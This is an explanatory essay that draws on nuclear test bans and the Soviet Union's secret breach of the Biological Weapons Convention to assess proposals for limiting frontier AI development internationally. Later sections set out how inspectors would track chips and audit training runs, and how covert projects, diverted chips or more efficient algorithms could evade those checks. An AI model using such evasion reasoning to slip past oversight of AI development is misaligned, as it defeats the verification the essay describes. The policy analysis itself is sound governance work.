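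In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand brought separate cases at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to stop the French tests. In June the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while it considered the cases. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, did not appear, and went on testing. New Zealand also sent a frigate towards the test site in protest.

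In 1974, French leaders announced that the atmospheric tests planned for that year would be the last. The court ruled in December that these public promises were legally binding and left it nothing to decide, so it never ruled on whether the tests had been illegal. The cases may have embarrassed France into stopping sooner, but the court could not make it stop, and stopping was easier because France could test underground instead.

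When France carried out a final series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case. The court refused, because the earlier case had concerned atmospheric tests.

### The comprehensive ban

By then, the main nuclear powers were giving up underground tests too. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. In September 1996, the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

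The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not entered into force. It must be ratified by all 44 countries listed in it, so any one of them can block it. The 1963 treaty needed only three ratifications and took effect about two months after signing, although France and China had not joined. If each country had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, all 44 would ratify only about 10% of the time, compared with 86% for three countries.

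Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia has also signed, but in 2023 it withdrew its 2000 ratification, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The ban has nevertheless had much of its intended effect. The only countries known to have carried out nuclear explosions since 1996 are India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017. A worldwide monitoring network, with most of its more than 300 planned stations now working, has made underground tests much easier to detect. It picked up even North Korea's first test, which yielded less than a kiloton. Countries now use computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction to learn some of what they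 used to learn from explosions.

In late October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then told Russian officials to prepare proposals for possible nuclear tests. Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

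Very small underground explosions are still hard to detect, so outsiders cannot easily settle such accusations. *30 years later*, published in September 2026 by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, stated that every signatory was complying with the treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported the same month that a 179th country had recently ratified it, but that American policy had put the voluntary halt to testing in doubt. Neither Washington nor Moscow was known to have carried out its threat by then.

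If the United States resumed explosive testing, it would probably gain less than its rivals. It has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so China has much more to learn from another round. If the United States responded to a rival's suspected small tests with open ones, Russia and China would also have a reason to stop hiding any tests they are conducting and to make them larger.

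## The 1972 ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons completely but provided for no inspections, even though a weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests was easier to verify because rivals could check it from outside each other's borders. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, while the United States, which had already given up its weapons, kept to the ban.

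Some of the risk fell on everyone, because a contagious disease that escaped from a weapons laboratory could have spread to any country, including the one developing the weapon.

### Why the United States disarmed first

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. It continued defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

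American officials said biological weapons had little military value. Their effects were slow and hard to predict, and the United States already had nuclear weapons, which were a more reliable way to deter or answer an attack.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that this message was misleading, because secret American trials had shown the weapons could kill huge numbers of people. On this view, Nixon's advisers feared poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb" and wanted to persuade them that it was not worth the effort. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

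Both explanations can be true. A weapon that kills on a huge scale adds little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but it could add a great deal to the power of a country with none. The United States stood to gain from a world without biological weapons, even if it had to give up its own first. Its renunciation is therefore weak evidence that states will give up weapons they believe they need.

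### What the convention bans

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from the slower talks on chemical ones. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. Governments began signing the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

Members of the 1972 treaty promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and had nine months to destroy any they held. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of these weapons in war.

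The convention allows members to keep dangerous organisms for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in quantities that suit those purposes. The same work can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. The convention created no agency to check that members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

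### Biopreparat

In the late 1960s, the Soviet programme was small and unproductive, and some generals wanted to close it because they thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Two men saved it, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics, and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, wanted better weapons.

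Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party's leaders would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed for a history of the programme thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win the leaders' support. A secret decree in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972.

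Many of those involved believed that the Americans were cheating too, or had at least heard so from the KGB, the Soviet security service. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that this false belief led Soviet officials to increase production of at least one weapon. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to give Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

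In August 1972, the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were being turned into a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because a country that had moved its weapons work elsewhere could have shown him the same buildings. If Soviet analysts thought there was a 60% chance that the Americans were cheating, and that a cheat would pass such a visit 95% of the time, a clean visit should have lowered their estimate only to 59%. If inspections caught 80% of cheats, a clean result would have lowered it to 23%. The lack of inspections therefore left the Americans unable to prove that they were honest, as well as hiding Soviet cheating.

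Better proof that the American programme had closed might still not have stopped the Soviet one. Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officers must have known about the closure, but military intelligence often exaggerated American threats to win money for projects that the generals favoured.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any nation has undertaken. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* cites accounts of about 30,000 staff at Biopreparat and another 10,000 under the Defence Ministry, as well as estimates of up to 100,000 in total.

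The budget is still secret, but the estimates of staff numbers allow a rough guess. At the average Soviet wage of about 200 roubles a month, pay for 40,000 to 100,000 people would have cost between 100 and 240 million roubles a year. Even if everything else cost five times as much as wages, the total would have been less than 2% of the 77 billion roubles that Mikhail Gorbachev gave as the country's defence spending in 1989. Cheating therefore cost the Soviet state fairly little money.

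### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the United States to give up biological weapons, doubted the American explanation at first. According to the National Security Archive, one reason was that an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988, Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the meat story. Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

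Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could visit Sverdlovsk only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), their paper on the investigation, reports that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The team instead used gravestones, doctors' notes, interviews with families and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their relatives. After removing three doubtful cases from the list and adding an unidentified man, the team counted 66 deaths. It also identified 11 survivors.

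The team then worked out the cause in three steps:

1. It mapped where 66 of the 77 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow band that ran about 4 km south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city.
2. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve classes at an army base inside the band. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April, which put the release within a few days.
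3. Weather records showed that during those days the wind had blown along the band only on 2 April. Livestock had also died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind. Russian pathologists who had carried out autopsies in 1979 also found that the victims had inhaled the anthrax.

Secrecy probably made the accident worse. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with. According to dates that Meselson and colleagues collected, at least 14 people had died before laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April.

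### Defectors and a confession

The accident aroused suspicion but did not reveal the programme's size. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain pressed Gorbachev in private, and in 1991 the two sides began visiting each other's facilities. Alibek, who had been a senior official in the programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and described it.

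Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992, he said that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. That year he also ordered an end to the offensive programme and acknowledged that it had violated the convention.

Russia later went back on the admission. Foreign inspectors had still not seen the main military laboratories when visits to Russian sites ended in the mid-1990s. Zilinskas writes that under Vladimir Putin, officials have again described the Soviet programme as purely defensive, and that the military institutes remain closed to outsiders. In 2016 he warned that Russia might start a new programme, but he based this on secrecy and public statements, not on evidence that it had done so.

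### What cheating bought

For almost two decades, the Soviet Union violated the ban by keeping a large arsenal of biological weapons, which the United States had given up. The Soviet Union is not known to have used these weapons in war or to have won any dispute because of them.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons could not deter an attack, because a country can't be deterred by weapons it doesn't know about, and revealing them would have shown that the Soviet Union was violating the ban. The former scientists interviewed by Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the military might have used the weapons against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China's much larger population, but none of them had a high enough clearance to know the plans. After a nuclear war, killing more Americans would have done little for a ruined Soviet Union. The weapons would have made more sense in a war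 with China, but the Soviet Union already had far more nuclear weapons than China did.

Alibek writes that the programme was more successful than the Kremlin had dared to hope. That seems true of its ability to make weapons, but the weapons didn't necessarily make the country better off. The clearest gains went to the people who ran the programme. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain influence and fund the researchers he favoured.

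The people of Sverdlovsk bore some of the harm. In the early 1970s, smallpox also escaped from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea and started an outbreak in a nearby port. Zilinskas counts five deaths, while other accounts give three. Nearly everyone in the area had been vaccinated or was vaccinated quickly, which helped keep the outbreak small. A disease without a vaccine might have spread much further.

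The programme also created a danger when its money ran out, because other countries could recruit its scientists. About 50 research and production centres had worked on it at least part of the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, and thousands of weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that one major centre lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, and that Iran tried hard to recruit former Soviet experts. The United States paid some of these scientists to do peaceful research.

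Cheating might have given the Soviet Union an advantage if it had faced an enemy without nuclear weapons, or if it could have protected its own people from a disease while its enemies could not. An untraceable attack would also be more tempting, since the victim wouldn't know whom to punish. Advances in biology could make some of these conditions more likely, but they could also make an accident far worse, especially with something like mirror life, against which the cheating country might have no defence either.

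### Did the ban fail?

On the simplest reading, the ban failed because it gave members no way to detect a reckless party. The Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale for about 20 years, and proof came mainly from defectors and the collapse of the Soviet government. Even after an accident killed 66 people in a large city, the violation remained in dispute for more than a decade. South Africa also had a secret programme in the 1980s, though a much smaller one.

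CBW Events (2026), which reports on the convention's meetings, acknowledges the convention's weaknesses but counts it as an "underlying success" that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared. On this reading, countries that obeyed the ban lost no decisive advantage, so they had little reason to abandon it when others cheated.

Events after 1989 support the second reading. Once the United States and Britain knew how large the Soviet programme was, they kept to the ban and pressed Moscow to stop, though they could have matched the programme. Nuclear weapons already protected them, so they had much less to fear from a rival's secret lead in biological weapons than from a lead in missiles.

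The convention therefore failed to prevent a violation, but the violation does not seem to have given the violator an advantage. That depended more on the weapons than on the treaty. If biological weapons could have won a war quickly and safely, the same treaty would have left the members that complied badly exposed. Even a violation that gains nothing can also start a pandemic by accident.

### The dispute over verification

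In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. That December, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

The American objection had some merit, since Biopreparat had legitimate civilian work to show visitors. But rejecting the protocol left members with almost no formal way to check on each other. The United States also came under suspicion in September 2001, when the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects that critics thought came close to breaking the convention.

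Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The eighth, in February 2026, made only modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

The ninth session went better. By late August, 93.5% of the draft report was agreed or nearly agreed, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But only five working days of negotiation remained. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether another forum might work better. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thought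 the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

The tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged members to agree that week on recommendations for the convention's 2027 review conference. The proposals include measures to improve international cooperation and a mechanism to assess scientific advances. The draft mostly sets out what later talks on verification should cover, so inspections would not begin soon even if members agreed to it.

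President Trump had raised hopes of something faster in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the announcement. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening. By January 2026, The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* had found little substance in the proposal, though it followed more than two decades of American opposition to verification. No such system was publicly known to be operating by early December.

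AI could help search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden weapons programme, but it would probably raise many false alarms. If five of 10,000 biological laboratories secretly worked on weapons, a system that flagged 99% of the guilty laboratories and 1% of the innocent ones would flag about 105, of which about 100 would be innocent. Inspectors could then visit 105 sites instead of 10,000, but the convention has no inspectors.

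## Proposals to limit AI development for everyone

The biological weapons ban survived without inspectors partly because the Soviet Union gained little by cheating. A company or state that secretly built much better AI might gain far more, so a limit on AI would need much stricter checks.

Two leaders in AI have said they would welcome slower development. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a "slightly slower pace" might help society adapt but would require coordination, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that he answered "I think so" when a Bloomberg journalist asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big companies joined.

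Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said he would prefer more time. The moderator pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. Instead, he wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

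Such offers don't commit either company to anything until everyone else accepts, so they are weak evidence of what either would do. But they suggest that both men would prefer a slow race to a fast one, and so would probably accept a rule that applied to everyone. Withholding chips from China differs from a common rule because it slows China down without committing it to any limit, and it works only until China can make enough good chips of its own.

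### Where to draw the line

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement did not specify who would decide when these conditions were met or how to enforce the ban.

MIRI published a detailed answer the next month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023, would have to be in a monitored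 facility.

If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 calculations and five years to reach 10^24. A group small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do very little alone.

A limit can also depend on how dangerous a system seems. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such a deal, called Plan A. The United States and China would first pause training, then let companies build more capable systems under a ceiling that the two countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause again, once AIs were about as good as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to align stronger ones. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

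Under Plan A, companies would publish their training methods so that outside assessors and foreign regulators could examine each developer's *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, which would undermine safety cases based on testing a model before release. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents eventually agree to a ban.

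A stricter version would cap the estimated probability of disaster. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency build AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster over the next 1 to 12 months, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation.

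A cap on each model's risk could still leave the total risk high. If 30 models a year each carried an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 26%. Regulators would have to limit the total risk and divide it among developers. They would also have to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that the government assign some of the auditors.

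Because nobody yet knows how to make a reliable safety case for a very capable model, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on computing power instead. *Close the Gates* (2023) argues for stopping short of superhuman general-purpose AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that training above a set amount of computation should trigger audits, and that a network of government safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

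A speed limit would restrict research instead of the size of a training run. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests that companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. By Gan's formula, the race would then take about 23.5 months instead of 18, so gaining years would require a much tighter limit.

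| | Prohibition (MIRI's draft) | Ceiling based on danger (Plan A) | Limit on computing power or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The United States, China and other members | The United States and China first, then other countries with major AI programmes or chip industries | Owners of many chips in the countries that adopt it |
| What inspectors measure | Size of training runs and topics of research | Capabilities and evidence of safety | Size of training runs, or the share of computing power spent on research |
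| How violations come to light | Chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers | Published research and mutual audits of data centres | Chip tracking and usage records |
| What happens to hold-outs | They get no chips and, as a last resort, members attack their AI facilities | They are offered access to AI and a share of the wealth | They get no chips, if the chipmaking countries take part |
| Who gains most by cheating | A state with a large hidden data centre, because everyone else has stopped | A developer that hides evidence of danger, or a state with lenient assessors | A developer with much more efficient algorithms |

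*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates a 95% chance of a great future after ten well-run years of Plan A, 50% after ten years of strict computing limits that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are guesses by someone who helped design the favoured option, but the reasoning is plausible because a limit that also stops safety research wastes much of the time it gains.

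### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would start with chips, because following a chip from the factory is much easier than searching a country for secret data centres. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how both countries would station auditors there and allow sales only to licensed buyers.

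They would then look for the chips already sold. Most are in data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant can produce. Customer records would help find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The owners would have to move those chips to licensed sites.

Next, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a smaller group of chips can answer customers' questions. Limiting the connections between groups would therefore make secret training much harder. Monitoring devices could also record samples of the work, which inspectors would repeat on their own machines. If an operator disguised 1% of its work and inspectors repeated 500 random samples, they would miss the cheating only 0.7% of the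 time.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that it would cost single-digit billions of dollars initially and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Inspectors would still have to visit to check the devices for tampering, and to check undeclared sites that used suspicious amounts of power.

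Whistleblowers could reveal a project that avoided all these checks, but the Soviet case is discouraging. Biopreparat, with about 30,000 staff, ran for around 17 years before a defector revealed its scale. If its staff was that large throughout, there was one such defection in about 500,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have a 0.2% chance of exposure each year. The true chance is probably much higher in a country whose researchers can travel and change jobs, but a treaty should not depend on whistleblowers.

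*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but warns that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face severe political obstacles. A treaty could therefore cover the largest data centres and leave out armed drones.

### Hidden projects and better algorithms

The AI Futures Project thinks a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The median estimate in *Additional research for Plan A* is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Under the same assumptions as before, that many chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 calculations in about half an hour. An earlier deal would help, because there would be fewer chips to hide.

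How soon a hidden project could catch up depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. With unchanged algorithms, a project with a twentieth of the computing power that a leading developer had before the deal would need 20 years to repeat one year of that developer's work. It would need about four years if better algorithms doubled what each chip could do every year.

MIRI would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress too, but it would publish new algorithms, which would also help cheats. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that publishing nearly all research would let a hidden project use 38% of the honest projects' progress, compared with 7% if researchers worked in strict isolation. But under the open system, outsiders would see about 90% of the information relevant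 to safety decisions, compared with essentially none under the closed one.

The same post estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on track to. That seems high for a system meant to make cheating pointless, though every developer can already keep its most dangerous research secret.

A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could undermine limits on chips. A commenter on the announcement of Plan A argued that researchers would probably discover how to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspecting giant data centres useless. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms works only with large amounts of computing power. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that huge improvements at small scale have been rare. That is a reason to expect chip limits to work for some years, but not indefinitely. By one rough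 estimate, a human brain does about as many calculations a second as a single H100 chip, so there may be no physical barrier to a far more efficient algorithm.

Ordinary computers could also become a loophole. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that China could not use 5% to 10% of the world's computers for a secret project. But if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, governments might have to limit it or redesign the chips to be useless for training AI.

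### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Slowing AI would delay whatever good it could do. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. People who put the chance of extinction at 20% will readily accept that tradeoff, but those who put it near zero will not.

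*Close the Gates* replies that AI short of superhuman could provide nearly all the benefits people really want. In Plan A's scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in one year during the slowdown, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3% a year. If they are right, a slowdown would cost much less than its critics fear, but it would also produce much less wealth to share.

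The checks could give governments dangerous power. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* objects that if the whole economy runs on AI, equipment that can read what goes in and out of data centres can spy on almost everything. Plan A's guarantee that nobody will store users' conversations covers only 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power, while the plan allows up to 100 billion H100s' worth without that protection. One of Plan A's authors answered that the deal would still work with far more private use, and that a few companies controlling the best AI in secret would be worse. That may be true, but another commenter pointed out that the governments running the system could drop the privacy rules. MIRI admits that its agreement creates some authoritarian risk, though it thinks the present course is riskier.

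Either government might also refuse the deal or break it. According to the same critique, China is unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections when it is only about eight months behind in AI and ahead in many other industries. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This works only if the trailing country fears losing and the leader thinks its lead is too small or too dangerous to rely on.

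Plan A would make progress reversible in case the deal breaks down. The world could build 10 or even 100 times as much computing power during a deal, which would make a renewed race much faster. American companies would therefore put new data centres in Mongolia, and Chinese companies would put theirs in Canada, so that each country could easily seize the other's. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips before the rival could take them. But a country whose economy depended less on AI might cause a collapse on purpose to hurt the other. Both governments would presumably want rules for settling disputes before they accepted that danger, and Plan A leaves most of those rules to negotiation.

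### When a limit should end

A limit might stay in force after the danger has passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that it is still unclear what conditions should allow governments to relax one. A fixed date is easy to check but may come before AI is safe. Waiting for scientists to agree avoids that problem, but it could let a small group of doubters, or a government that benefits from the limit, keep the limit in place indefinitely.

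The opposite danger, that a deal collapses, may be greater. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. At a constant yearly risk, only about 18% of such deals would last 25 years intact. This is the main argument for using the time to build and study better AI instead of stopping completely, which is what MIRI favors. Plan A concedes that a full stop would be better if the deal were stable, or if more capable AIs added more danger than help.

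### The politics in late 2026

Together, the United States and China could limit most of the world's AI development. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

But the two governments are building rival institutions. In June, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring AI growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way to share innovation. All 193 UN members met in Geneva that month to discuss AI governance and plan to meet again in New York in May 2027.

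President Trump's June 2026 order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, and the September accord with AI companies is voluntary. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

Some proposals would prepare for a limit without adopting one yet. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the government's existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. By early December, those talks had not produced an agreement to limit AI development. The AI Futures Project estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen.

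On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings about the danger.

Even if the nonprofits won, a court in California could not bind Chinese developers. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If it does, an American limit would slow both countries for a while, but China could take the lead if it were able to keep advancing alone.
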